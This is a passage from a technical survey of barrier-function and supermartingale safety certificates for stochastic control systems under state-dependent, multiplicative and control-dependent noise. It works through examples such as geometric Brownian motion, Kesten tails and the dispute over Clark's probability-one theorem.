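Far from the origin, the leading terms dominate and the system behaves like x⁺ = (0.9 + 0.3w)x. Each step multiplies the second moment by 0.90 and the fourth moment by about 1.12. The barrier x⁴/10⁴ therefore needs β ≈ 0.118, and its bound is vacuous after nine steps.

A search at degree 4 can also mix x⁴ with x², so it never does worse than a search at degree 2. The best mixture is B(x) = (x⁴ + 118.34x²)/21,834, with β = 0.000054. For this B,

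B(x) + β − E[B(x⁺) | x] = 0.1178x²(100 − x²)/21,834.

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by 100 − x², which is nonnegative on the safe set, so the sum-of-squares test accepts it. The failure bound is 0.0054. Going from degree 2 to degree 4 divides the bound by about 500 under additive noise but by less than 2 under this multiplicative noise. Doubling the width of the safe set divides the bound from x⁴ by 16 under additive noise, but divides the bound from the best mixture by only 4 under multiplicative noise.

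The fourth moment of the state can grow even when the state converges to zero with probability one. This happens for x⁺ = (0.9 + 0.3w)x, whose fourth moment increases by a factor of about 69,000 over 100 steps. A few very rare paths account for nearly all of the moment. *Stochasticity in Feedback Loops; Great Expectations and Guaranteed Ruin* (2019) studies feedback loops that combine heavy tails with this kind of convergence.

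Moments of different orders behave differently because each step adds an independent random amount, with mean μ and variance v, to the logarithm of |x|. After t steps |x| is roughly lognormal, and its p-th moment has changed by a factor of about exp[tp(μ + pv/2)]. Here μ is negative, so low moments shrink, but moments grow when p is large enough that pv/2 exceeds |μ|. *Moment instabilities in multidimensional systems with noise* derives this formula and finds the same pattern in systems with many dimensions, where all moments above some order diverge.

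"Stable" therefore has to refer to a particular moment. Jia, Ni and Wang (2026), in *Stabilizing Rate of Stochastic Linear Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, compute how fast a controller can make the second moment decay. They note that this rate depends on the norm used to measure the random state, unlike in a deterministic linear system. *Universality and Control of Fat Tails* (2023) estimates the weakest linear feedback that keeps a chosen moment stable. In the example, a slightly stronger controller that lowers the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.86 makes the fourth moment shrink by 3 per cent per step instead of growing by 12 per cent.

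### Kesten's theorem

When the system also has some constant noise, the state settles into a stationary distribution instead of converging to zero. Kesten's theorem describes the tails of that distribution for recursions of the form x⁺ = Ax + b, where A and b are random and drawn afresh at each step. *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem* (Kevei, 2016) states the theorem for nonnegative A, with κ defined as the positive number for which E[A^κ] = 1. Under mild further conditions, the probability that the state exceeds t is close to Ct^(−κ) for large t, where C is a constant. *Slowly varying asymptotics* states the result for A of either sign, with κ defined by E|A|^κ = 1.

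This power-law tail is much heavier than a Gaussian tail, and it appears even when A and b are Gaussian. In the example, the multiplier 0.9 + 0.3w exceeds 1 about 37 per cent of the time. A run of such multipliers can carry the state far out, in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the distance. Each further step multiplies the probability of the run by a roughly constant factor, so the probability of reaching t is exponential in log t, which is a power of t.

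When the noise is Gaussian, the example's noise term σ(x)w is equivalent to a random multiplier on x plus additive noise. Given x, the sum (0.9 + 0.3w)x + 0.1v, where v is a standard normal variable independent of w, is Gaussian with mean 0.9x and variance 0.01 + 0.09x², which matches the example's transition kernel. *The tail of the stationary distribution of a random coefficient AR(q) model* (Kluppelberg and Pergamenchtchikov, 2004) proves this equivalence for Gaussian models in which the next state depends on any number of past states.

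For other noise distributions the equivalence fails, and Borkovec (2001), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the sample autocovariance and autocorrelation function*, sees no obvious way to rewrite the system as a linear recursion. Borkovec and Klüppelberg prove the power law without one, working directly with this one-dimensional system under general assumptions about the noise.

The exponent κ determines which powers of |x| can serve as barriers far from the origin, because powers below κ shrink on average and powers above it grow.

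| s₁ | κ | Even powers that shrink on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.9 | 2 to 20 |
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 2, 4 and 6 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | None |

At s₁ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the multiplicative noise is a tenth of the state, yet x³⁰ grows on average. At s₁ = 0.5, κ lies between 1.5 and 2, which is why the barrier |x|^1.5 worked earlier where x² failed. At s₁ = 0.3, the power 3 is just below κ. The barrier (|x|/10)³ bounds the failure probability by about 0.001, a fifth of the best bound from a mixture of x² and x⁴, but |x|³ isn't a polynomial.

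No choice of B can recover all of the loss, because the stationary distribution has a heavier tail under multiplicative noise than under additive Gaussian noise. For s₁ = 0.3, the stationary probability of being beyond a large distance falls by a factor of about 9.5 when that distance doubles. With additive Gaussian noise, it falls by a factor that grows rapidly with the distance. A bound that fell that fast would be false under multiplicative noise.

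### Exponential barriers

Steinhardt and Tedrake use barriers of the form exp(½xᵀSx) − 1, where S is a positive definite matrix. They chose exponentials because these can prove much smaller failure probabilities than polynomials, and because they avoid the high degrees that polynomials produce in discrete time. Their noise matrix can depend on the state. In one dimension, with B(x) = exp(cx²) − 1, the expected score is

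E[B(x⁺) | x] = (1 − 2cσ²)^(−1/2) exp(cf²/(1 − 2cσ²)) − 1,

where f and σ are functions of x. The formula holds only where 2cσ(x)² < 1. Elsewhere the average is infinite, because the score grows faster with w than the Gaussian density falls. With a cubic or higher term in the exponent, the average can be infinite however small the noise is.

Under additive noise, these barriers give extremely small failure bounds. In the example with s₁ = 0 and c = 5, the bound for 100 steps is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. With s₁ = 0.3, the same barrier has a finite average only where 0.01 + 0.09x² < 0.1, or |x| < 1. At every safe state with |x| ≥ 1, the average is infinite, so the expected-growth condition fails for any finite β.

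A bounded safe set makes the average finite again if c is small enough. The largest noise variance in the safe set is 9.01, so the average is finite for any c below 0.055. The expected-growth condition requires c to be about ten times smaller. At c = 0.0058, the bound is 0.007, but at c = 0.006 it worsens to nearly 0.5. At the smaller value, exp(cx²) rises only from 1 at the origin to 1.8 at the edge, so the barrier is almost quadratic and proves little more than x² does. Steinhardt and Tedrake ensure a finite average by requiring the trace of GᵀSG to be at most 2b − b² throughout the region, for some b below 1, so the noisiest state in the region limits how steep the barrier can be.

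Capping the barrier at 1 always keeps the average finite, and the proof needs no higher value on unsafe states, but a steep barrier still fails. If the barrier with c = 5 is rescaled to equal 1 at |x| = 10, its value at x = 9.9 is below 0.0001. But from there the next state lies beyond 10 with probability 0.36, so β has to be about 0.36.

Bounded noise also makes every average finite, but it doesn't necessarily remove the large excursions. If |w| is at most 3, the multiplier 0.9 + 0.3w can reach 1.8, and the tail still follows a power law. The power law disappears if |w| is at most 1/3, because then the multiplier never exceeds 1.

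One of Steinhardt and Tedrake's examples has state-dependent noise. A controller balances a pole on a cart using noisy measurements, which add four noise sources to the motion, each with a strength that depends on the pole's angle. They compute failure bounds for one hour of operation. They also verify a simple pendulum with constant noise over 360,000 steps. Near the upright position, they prove a failure probability of about 10⁻³, while their estimate for the linearized system is about 10⁻¹⁰.

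Barrier bounds loosen far more when the noise doesn't fit the form f + Gw. For a rimless wheel rolling down a random slope, the slope angle enters the dynamics through a cosine. Treating the angle as an extra state variable proves only that the chance of stopping within 50 impacts is at most one half. Linearizing the noise gives the same bound for 12,647 impacts, but only for the simplified model. A computation on a fine grid of states gives an average time to failure of about 643,600 impacts.

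Exponential barriers aren't always better than polynomial ones, even with constant noise. In a one-dimensional continuous-time test by Santoyo and colleagues, a polynomial of degree 16 gave tighter bounds than the exponential method, whose bound became vacuous at high noise. They also used a more flexible condition on the expected growth, so the polynomial itself may account for only part of the improvement.

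### Bounds based on the variance

Instead of making B steeper, one can use more information about the noise. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, replace Ville's inequality with Freedman's inequality, which also uses the variance of each step. They work with a safety margin h(x), such as the distance to an obstacle, which is nonnegative at safe states. In one version of their theorem, three conditions must hold at every step:

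- the expected margin falls by at most r,
- the actual margin is never more than δ below its expected value,
- the variance of the next margin, given the present state, is at most σ².

Let λ = h(x₀) − Nr be the part of the initial margin left after N steps of expected loss. With ℓ = λ/δ and v = Nσ²/δ², the failure probability is at most

(v/(ℓ + v))^(ℓ + v) · e^ℓ.

For λ = 5, δ = 1, σ² = 0.01 and N = 100, this gives 0.003. Ville's inequality requires an upper limit M on the margin and gives 1 − λ/M, which is 0.5 for M = 10. Cosner and colleagues prove that their bound is at least as tight as Ville's whenever λδ ≥ Nσ² and λ ≤ M − 2.6δ. Their bound also applies to margins without an upper limit. They use it for a simulated walking robot that has to avoid a round obstacle, with the distance to the obstacle as the margin.

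The theorem allows state-dependent noise because it requires only upper bounds on δ and σ². Using their largest values over the safe set is valid for any h, unlike substituting worst-case additive noise. But the paper's method for computing the two bounds assumes bounded additive noise. If the noise has the form G(x)w, the bounds have to cover the largest G in the safe set, which may not exist if the set is unbounded, such as all the space around an obstacle. Gaussian noise has no finite δ even when it is additive.

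Using a single σ² can also lose much of the advantage. Suppose the variance is 0.01 in most of the safe set and 0.2 in a small noisy part, where the system spends 5 of its 100 steps. The variances add up to 1.95, and with λ = 5 and δ = 1 the formula gives a bound of 0.02. Using 0.2 for every step raises the total to 20 and the bound to 0.56.

The smaller total is valid because the proof adds up the variances of the individual steps before replacing each with σ². But under state-dependent noise, that total is random. One can set a limit on it, apply the formula with that limit, and add the probability that the total exceeds it. Bounding that probability requires a separate proof, such as a certificate that limits the time spent in the noisy part.

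For purely multiplicative noise, widening the safe set doesn't tighten the bound if δ and σ² are worst-case values. With the margin R − |x|, a multiplier of 0.9 + 0.3w with |w| at most 3, and a start at or near the origin, the limit δ is about 0.9R and σ² is about 0.09R², so R cancels from both ℓ and v. For 100 steps, the bound is about 0.95 at every R, even if the expected margin never falls.

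## Continuous time: noise that vanishes, and guarantees with probability one

A bound over N steps does not show whether a noisy system can stay safe forever. In continuous time, this question can often be settled exactly, and the answer depends mainly on where the noise vanishes. A system whose noise never vanishes cannot stay in a bounded safe set forever. If the noise fades to zero at an equilibrium or at the edge of the set, the system may stay inside forever, in some cases with probability one.

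### How varying noise changes the generator

The generator is AB = ∇B·f + ½ tr(GGᵀ∇²B), so noise enters only through the second derivatives of B. In one dimension the noise term is ½σ(x)²B″(x). For the score |x|^p and a drift of ax, the size of the noise term relative to the drift term depends on how σ grows.

| Noise strength | Drift term | Noise term |
|---|---|---|
| s (constant) | pa·\|x\|^p | ½p(p − 1)s²·\|x\|^(p−2) |
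| σx | pa·\|x\|^p | ½p(p − 1)σ²·\|x\|^p |
| σx² | pa·\|x\|^p | ½p(p − 1)σ²·\|x\|^(p+2) |

Constant noise dominates near the origin and matters less further out, while the reverse is true for noise that grows like x². Under multiplicative noise, the two terms of AB stay in the same proportion everywhere, so AB has the same sign at every state except the origin.

In several dimensions one gust can drive several states at once. If it pushes x₁ with strength g₁ and x₂ with strength g₂, the noise term is

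½g₁²B₁₁ + g₁g₂B₁₂ + ½g₂²B₂₂,

where the subscripts on B mark second derivatives. The middle part is the cross term. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the positions of two drones, and the score is the squared gap between them, (x₁ − x₂)². A shared gust that pushes both equally, with strength g, leaves the gap unchanged, and the cross term of −2g² duly cancels the other two. Separate gusts of the same strength have no cross term and contribute 2g². For the score (x₁ + x₂)², a shared gust contributes 4g², twice as much as separate gusts. Leaving out the cross term is therefore merely cautious for one score and unsound for the other.

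When G varies with the state, the cross term can also change sign. A gust of strength g along a vehicle's heading θ has g₁g₂ = ½g² sin 2θ, which is positive for headings between 0 and 90 degrees and negative between 90 and 180.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, write the generator as a sum over all pairs of states, which includes the cross terms. The formula in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* has only the squared terms. It is correct if each noise source drives a single state, as in that paper's pendulum and two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion examples, but not if one source, such as a gust, drives two states.

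### Geometric Brownian motion, worked exactly

Geometric Brownian motion, dX = aX dt + σX dW, is simple enough to solve completely. Let it start at x₀ > 0, and call it unsafe once it reaches R. The table gives

A|x|^p = p(a + (p − 1)σ²/2)|x|^p,

so for positive p the score is a supermartingale when a + (p − 1)σ²/2 ≤ 0. The largest power that qualifies is p = 1 − 2a/σ², which is positive if σ² > 2a. At this power the generator is zero everywhere except at the origin, which the system never reaches.

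Ville's inequality, applied to the score (x/R)^p, then bounds the chance of ever reaching R by

(x₀/R)^(1 − 2a/σ²).

This bound is the exact probability. The logarithm of X drifts at the rate a − σ²/2, which is negative here, so a path that never reaches R converges to zero. Every path therefore ends with a score of either 1 or 0, and the average final score is the probability of ending with 1. Since the generator is zero, this average equals the initial score.

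With a = 0.4, σ = 1 and x₀/R = 0.1, the exponent is 0.2 and the chance of ever reaching R is 0.63. A quadratic certificate fails because Ax² = 1.8x² is positive. Its best bound on the failure probability up to time T is 0.01e^(1.8T), which becomes vacuous after about 2.6 time units. Even |x| fails, because its average grows at rate 0.4.

In this example, no certificate that is differentiable at the origin can give a nontrivial bound for all time. The condition AB ≤ 0 means that B is a concave function of s = x^0.2. If B has a finite slope in x at the origin, its slope in s there is zero, because x = s⁵ has zero slope at s = 0. A concave function with zero slope at the origin cannot increase from there, so B(x₀) ≥ B(R) ≥ 1 and the bound is vacuous. This rules out every polynomial and every neural network built from smooth units.

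A small target around the origin removes the difficulty. If the process stops on reaching |x| ≤ 0.01R, it gets there before reaching R with probability

(1 − 0.1^0.2)/(1 − 0.01^0.2) = 0.61.

This is higher than the 0.37 for never reaching R, because a path that reaches the target counts as a success even if it would have escaped later. The certificate now only has to work between 0.01R and R, where x^0.2 is smooth and polynomials can approximate it.

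*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) tests polynomial certificates on a case of this kind, with a = −1 and σ² = 0.5, so the exponent is 5. The system starts between 0.7 and 0.9 and has to reach |x| ≤ 0.1 before |x| = 1. From 0.9, the worst start, it succeeds with probability 0.4095. A polynomial of degree 4 proves a lower bound of 0.35, and one of degree 8 proves 0.408. The example is favourable because, with an exponent of 5, the exact probability is a polynomial for positive x. Numerical error also affects the results. With one choice of settings, the search proves 0.3 at degree 8 but fails at degree 10, even though the degree-10 search includes every polynomial of degree 8.

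### Noise that stabilizes

Without noise, the system with a = 0.4 grows like e^(0.4t) and reaches R from 0.1R after 5.8 time units. Noise with σ = 1 stabilizes the system, which then converges to zero with probability one and has a 37 per cent chance of never reaching R.

This happens because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. A gain of 50 per cent followed by a loss of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original amount. Random percentage changes therefore shrink a typical path at the rate σ²/2, which is 0.5 here and exceeds the growth rate of 0.4. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* gives a similar comparison for a = σ = 1, where a path's growth rate falls from 1 without noise to ½ with it. As with the moments in discrete time, rare large paths keep the average growing, here at the full rate a.

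Stronger noise makes this system safer, but only up to a point.

| σ | Chance of ever reaching R from 0.1R |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.11 |

When a is positive, the exponent 1 − 2a/σ² stays below 1, so the failure probability stays above x₀/R however strong the noise is. Proving a safety probability of 0.99 would therefore require x₀ to be less than R/100.

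Replacing the state-dependent noise with worst-case additive noise would hide the effect, because under constant noise of strength σR the system is certain to reach the edge. A model without noise also predicts certain failure. Only a model in which the noise scales with the state gives the correct answer of 0.63.

### Why constant noise rules out safety for all time

The stable system dX = −X dt + 0.3 dW has constant noise, and its safe set is |x| < 1. The state settles into a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.21, so the edge of the safe set is 4.7 standard deviations from the mean. The system still leaves eventually, with probability one. For some fixed q > 0, the noise has at least probability q of carrying the state out within one time unit from any safe starting point, so the chance of staying safe for n units is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to zero. Xue relies on the general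 result, which holds for any bounded set in which the noise never vanishes.

Although the process eventually leaves, it takes about 19,000 time units on average in this example, so a guarantee for 100 units is still useful.

A system can stay in a bounded safe set forever only if the noise vanishes somewhere suitable. This can be an equilibrium, such as the origin for geometric Brownian motion, where a path that comes close meets less and less noise and may never move away again. It can also be the boundary of the safe set. Noise that vanishes at a point the system only passes through generally does not help, because it returns as soon as the state moves on.

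The alternative is to stop the process at a target. In two dimensions, with the same pull and a noise strength of 0.3 in each direction, Xue considers the probability of reaching a disc of radius 0.25 before leaving the unit disc. From a distance of 0.75, the exact probability is 0.9846, and a degree-14 polynomial gives a proven lower bound of 0.98. The guarantee does not cover what happens after the system reaches the target.

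Some specifications also cover what happens after the system reaches its target. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* also requires the system to remain in its target forever with a given probability, and assumes that the drift and the noise vanish at the equilibrium. The paper's pendulum doesn't meet this assumption because its noise is constant. It is certain to leave any bounded target eventually, so it can't satisfy that part of the specification.

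### The dispute over probability one

Control engineers often use the safety margin h(x) as the barrier function, with h positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Without noise, a controller that ensures dh/dt ≥ −h keeps the system safe forever, because h can't fall faster than e^(−t), so it never reaches zero. Engineers call such an h a zeroing barrier function.

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) extended this to noisy systems by replacing the time derivative with the generator. In Theorem 3, Clark stated that if the controller ensures Ah ≥ −h wherever h is positive, the system stays safe for all time with probability one. The result was attractive because it seemed to need only bounded control, and at least five later papers relied on it.

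Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, pointed out that Clark's result conflicted with the work of Wang and colleagues, in which systems of this kind can leave the safe set. They examined a one-dimensional system with constant noise. Its controller satisfies Clark's condition, but the drift can be zero at the edge of the safe set, so that only noise acts on the state there.

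The next year, *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), which Clark himself co-wrote, settled the matter with a counterexample. It uses pure Brownian motion, dx = dW, with the safe set x ≥ 0 and the margin h = x. The generator of h is zero, which is at least −h, so the condition holds. But from a start at x = 1, Brownian motion falls below zero within one time unit with probability 0.32, and eventually with probability one.

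The proof contained a subtle error. Clark followed the margin as it crossed a fixed level θ downwards and upwards in turn, and proved by induction that a bound held through each crossing. This covers all time only if the crossing times tend to infinity. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in every interval starting at that moment, however short. All the crossing times then coincide, so the induction never gets past that instant, even with infinitely many steps.

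Clark's paper also had a theorem for reciprocal barrier functions such as 1/h, which grow without limit towards the edge. Its proof had the same gap. So and colleagues could neither repair that argument nor find a counterexample, but they proved the theorem another way, using local time, which measures how long a path spends at a given level. Probability-one safety is therefore possible, but under a stricter condition.

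### The condition at the edge

The margin h follows dh = μ dt + ς dW, where ς = ∇h·G is the noise across the edge. Over a short time Δ, the drift changes the margin by about μΔ and the noise changes it by about ς√Δ. For Δ = 0.0001, √Δ is a hundred times as large as Δ, and the ratio grows as Δ shrinks. So if ς isn't zero at the edge, no bounded drift can keep the system from crossing it. Noise along the edge is less serious. On a circular edge, it still pushes the state outward on average, through the second-derivative term, but a bounded control can offset that.

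The corrected condition of So and colleagues is

μ − ς²/h ≥ −h²α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If the drift μ never exceeds some limit M, then ς² can be at most Mh + h³α(h). The noise across the edge must therefore fade to zero at least as fast as the square root of the margin. Nishimura and Hoshino put the choice in similar terms: either the noise is zero at the boundary, or the control generally has to grow without limit there.

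Even unbounded control must grow fast enough near the edge to keep the system from reaching it. For constant noise, So and colleagues show that the system can still reach the edge with positive probability under an unbounded drift of h^(−1/2). A drift of cς²/h keeps the system away from the edge with probability one if c is at least ½.

Brownian motion illustrates the threshold. In d dimensions, its distance Y from the origin has unit noise and a drift of (d − 1)/(2Y), a formula that Wang and colleagues derive. In two dimensions c is exactly ½, and the path never returns to its exact starting point. In one dimension there is no such drift, and the path returns repeatedly.

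The condition of So and colleagues, which corresponds to c = 1 near the edge, therefore requires about twice the necessary drift. Some systems that are safe without any control also fail it. For example, geometric Brownian motion never reaches zero, but it fails the condition near zero when h = x and σ² > a. Nishimura and Hoshino's condition for probability one has −kh on the right-hand side, where the designer chooses the constant k. Geometric Brownian motion satisfies this condition near zero for a large enough k, because μ and ς²/h are both proportional to h.

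### What bounded control can guarantee

Real motors have limits, so under noise that doesn't fade at the edge the realistic aim is a probability below one. Wang and colleagues illustrate the cost of insisting on certainty with the system dx = (x + u) dt + σ dW and the safe set x < 1. Without noise, the reciprocal barrier 1/h, with h = 1 − x, requires u ≤ h³ − x, which is about −1 at the edge. With noise it requires

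u ≤ h³ − x − σ²/h.

The paper gives the last term as 2σ²/h, but the 2 cancels with the ½ in the generator, leaving σ²/h. With σ = 0.1, this term is 1 at a margin of 0.01 and 100 at a margin of 0.0001.

Their alternative is to require only Ah ≥ 0, so that the margin doesn't shrink on average. If h never exceeds c, then c − h is a nonnegative supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the system stays safe forever with probability at least h(x₀)/c. Clark's weaker condition, Ah ≥ −h, guarantees only a probability of (h(x₀)/c)e^(−T) up to time T. This bound is at most 0.37 after one time unit and less than 0.01 after five.

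But a bounded safe set can't satisfy Ah ≥ 0 throughout if the noise never vanishes. Where h is largest, its slope is zero and it normally curves downwards, so noise there lowers h on average. The maximum principle for differential equations extends this to functions with flat tops. So the noise again has to vanish at a suitable place, or the process has to stop at a target.

Suppose the system above has σ = 0.1, starts at x = 0.8 and stops if it gets back to x = 0. The control u = −x meets the condition Ah ≥ 0 and cancels the drift, so only noise moves the state, and it reaches x = 0 safely with probability 0.2. Adding a small constant inward push, so that u = −x − 0.1, reduces the failure probability from 0.8 to less than 0.02. This control never exceeds 1.1 in size, whereas reducing the failure probability to zero would require unlimited control.

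The second figure comes from Nishimura and Hoshino's condition that Ah ≥ ½bς² for some b > 0, which makes exp(−bh) a supermartingale. Here Ah = 0.1 and ς² = 0.01, so b = 20 and the failure probability is at most e^(−20 × 0.2), or about 0.018. The condition suits noise that varies with the state because it requires a large Ah only where the noise across the edge is strong.

They impose it only in a strip near the edge, so that it doesn't restrict the controller elsewhere. From a start inside the strip, exp(−bh(x₀)) bounds the chance of reaching the edge before returning to the interior. Their Theorem 5 states a bound for all time from any start beyond the strip, but the proof covers only a single pass through the strip. In one of their examples, with constant noise and bounded control, the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.865 of staying within −1 < x < 1 forever. The true probability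 is zero, because constant noise eventually drives the state out of any bounded interval. The 0.865 bound is valid for each visit to the strip, but the risk accumulates over repeated visits.

### When a certificate must exist

Two theorems from 2026 are continuous-time counterparts of Xue's discrete-time result that a polynomial certificate exists if the system is safe enough. Both require noise that does not vanish, but in different regions.

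Xue's theorem on reaching a target uses a function v with a fixed small rate α > 0. In its simplest form the conditions are

- v ≥ ε at every initial state,
- Av ≥ αv everywhere between the target and the edge of the safe set,
- v ≤ 1 on the boundary of the target,
- v ≤ 0 on the edge of the safe set.

Such a function proves that the system reaches the target safely with probability at least ε. Conversely, if the true probability exceeds ε at every initial state, some polynomial satisfies the conditions. The proof starts from a discounted probability, in which a path that reaches the target at time τ counts as e^(−ατ) instead of 1. For small α, this is close to the true probability. Subtracting a small constant makes all four inequalities strict, so they also hold for a polynomial that is close enough to the resulting function in value and in first and second derivatives.

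This requires the discounted probability to be smooth, which the theorem ensures by assuming that the noise acts in every direction at every safe state outside the target. As in discrete time, multiplicative noise is acceptable if it vanishes only inside the target. If the target shrinks to the origin, the assumption fails. For a = 0.4 and σ = 1, the conclusion then fails too, because no differentiable function can be used to prove anything.

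The companion theorem, in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, concerns staying in a bounded safe set for a limited time. There is no target set to leave out, so the theorem requires the noise to be active throughout the safe set, including its boundary. It therefore does not apply to any system that can stay in such a set forever.

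Here the assumption is sometimes stronger than necessary. For geometric Brownian motion started at x₀, the probability of reaching R within a fixed time falls faster than any power of x₀ as x₀ approaches zero. The exact failure probability is therefore smooth at the origin, and the approximation argument still works. A general theorem for vanishing noise would need to distinguish such cases from those in which smoothness fails.

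As in discrete time, neither theorem limits the degree of the polynomial. The finite-time paper tests only constant noise. For Brownian motion that starts within 0.1 of the centre of the interval from −1 to 1, the largest probability of leaving the interval within one time unit is 0.634. Polynomials of degree 8 give an upper bound of 0.7, and those of degree 16 give 0.66. Convergence is slower than in Xue's example with multiplicative noise, but that example has no time limit and involves a target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

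### Itô or Stratonovich

All the calculations so far treat dX = aX dt + σX dW as an Itô equation, in which the noise over each short interval multiplies the state at the start of the interval. In a Stratonovich equation, the noise multiplies the average of the states at the start and the end. The two interpretations agree for constant noise but differ for multiplicative noise. The state at the end already includes the effect of the noise, so the average is slightly above the starting state when the noise pushes the state up and slightly below it when the noise pushes the state down. This correlation adds σ²X/2 to the drift, so a Stratonovich equation with growth rate a is equivalent to an Itô equation with growth rate a + σ²/2.

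The difference can decide whether a certificate is valid. With a = −0.2 and σ = 0.5, the average of x² changes at the following rates:

- Itô: 2a + σ² = −0.15
- Stratonovich: 2a + 2σ² = +0.10

So x² proves safety for all time under the Itô interpretation but not under Stratonovich. The exact probability of ever reaching R also changes, because the exponent 1 − 2a/σ² becomes −2a/σ². For x₀/R = 0.1, the probability is 0.1^2.6 ≈ 0.0025 under Itô and 0.1^1.6 ≈ 0.025 under Stratonovich. Noise also no longer stabilizes the system under Stratonovich, because the logarithm of X drifts at rate a regardless of σ. A system with a = 0.4 therefore grows without limit and is certain to reach R.

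The choice between the Itô and Stratonovich equations depends on where the noise comes from. A digital simulation that draws a new random number at each step and multiplies it by the current state approaches the Itô equation as the steps shrink. A real gust is a continuous signal that varies quickly but smoothly, so the ordinary rules of calculus apply to it. The logarithm of X is then log x₀ + at plus σ times the accumulated gust, which approaches the Stratonovich solution as the gusts become shorter. For a one-dimensional gust model with noise strength σ(x), the designer should therefore add ½σ(x)σ′(x) to the drift before computing the generator.

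## When the controller's own commands create the noise

A motor never delivers exactly the thrust that the controller commands. If the error has a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the command, a 1-kilogram drone hovering on 9.8 newtons has a random acceleration with a standard deviation of 0.49 m/s², and doubling the thrust doubles it. The command depends on the state, so this noise does too, and everything proved so far applies to it. But the designer determines how the noise varies with the state by choosing the controller. A stronger correction pulls the machine back faster but also makes its motion noisier. For an unstable machine with enough of this noise, no correction satisfies the certificate conditions with B = x² and β = 0.

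A hovering drone needs thrust even at its target position. If u₀ is the hover thrust and kx the correction, the noise is s(u₀ + kx)w, which doesn't vanish at the equilibrium, so the drone can't stay in a bounded safe set forever. The noise is also larger when the drone is sinking than when it is rising, because a sinking drone needs more thrust. A satellite or a balanced robot joint needs no torque at rest, so u₀ = 0. The calculations below use this simpler case.

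### The best gain and the noise limit

Take the system x⁺ = ax + (b + sw)u, where w has mean zero and unit variance. Here a is the growth without control, b is the average effect of a command, and s is the size of the error. With u = kx,

E[(x⁺)² | x] = [(a + bk)² + s²k²]x².

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best gain, k = −ab/(b² + s²), and the smallest possible factor, a²s²/(b² + s²). Without noise the best gain is −a/b, which brings the state to zero in one step. The table shows the results for a = 1.5 and b = 1.

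| s | Best gain | Factor at the best gain | Factor at gain −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | −0.91 | 0.88 | 1.44 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 1.125 | 2.25 |

When the factor is at most 1, x² is a supermartingale and gives a guarantee for all time. At s = 0.8, a controller tuned ignoring the noise makes the second moment grow by 44 per cent per step, while the weaker gain makes it shrink by 12 per cent. At s = 1, every gain makes it grow. For |a| > 1, the second moment can shrink only if s² < b²/(a² − 1), which here means s < 0.894. If |a| ≤ 1, a weak enough gain makes it shrink for any s.

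A neural network is subject to the same limit. At any nonzero state x it outputs a single number u = π(x), and the ratio π(x)/x acts as k, so at s = 1 the average of (x⁺)² is at least 1.125x² whatever the network outputs. Below the limit, the network has to keep π(x)/x within a certain interval at every nonzero state. That interval is −2.5 to −0.5 without noise but only −1.19 to −0.64 at s = 0.8, which leaves much less room for error.

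Above the limit, x² can still give a guarantee for a short time under the conditions of Chen and colleagues, which allow the expected score to grow by a constant factor at each step. If the system at s = 1 starts within |x| ≤ 0.1 and has to keep |x| below 1, its probability of failing within N steps is at most 0.01 × 1.125^N. This bound is 0.11 for 20 steps and exceeds 1 beyond 39 steps.

Motor errors are usually far too small to reach the limit. With b = 1 and s = 0.05, the limit on a is 20, so the state would have to grow twentyfold in each step. At s = 1, Gaussian noise reverses the effect of the command 16 per cent of the time, which no working motor does. An unreliable radio link could more realistically reach the limit. If the link drops each command with probability p, then b = 1 − p and s² = p(1 − p), and the smallest factor is a²p. For a = 1.5, the second moment can shrink only if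 the link loses fewer than 44 per cent of the commands.

### How the gain responds to noise

Control theorists worked out most of this in the 1960s and 1970s through linear-quadratic control, which chooses commands to minimize the average of a quadratic function such as qx² + ru². Under additive noise, the best gain doesn't depend on how strong the noise is. *Optimal Stationary Control of a Linear System with State-Dependent Noise* (Wonham, 1966) showed that when the noise grows with the state, the best gain depends strongly on the noise. An optimal controller still exists if the noise is weak enough, and it is still linear. In an example with n state variables and noise of strength g|x|, the gain approaches ng²/b as g grows. The gain is higher because driving the state toward zero also reduces the noise.

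Kleinman (1969), in *Optimal stationary control of linear systems with control-dependent noise*, found that the optimal controller is also linear when the noise is proportional to the command, and Haussmann (1971), in *Optimal Stationary Control with State and Control Dependent Noise*, combined the two cases. Control-dependent noise has the opposite effect on the gain. For the one-dimensional system, the minimum total cost from state x is Px² for some number P, and the best gain is

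k = −abP/(r + s²P + b²P).

The noise term s²P is added to r, the weight on control effort, so it further penalizes large commands. With a = 1.5 and b = q = r = 1, raising s from 0 to 0.5 to 0.8 weakens the gain from −1.09 to −1.00 to −0.88. The cost P rises from 2.6 to 4.0 to 14.8 and becomes infinite at s = 0.894. *Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise* (2020) gives the generalized Riccati equation for P in systems with many states.

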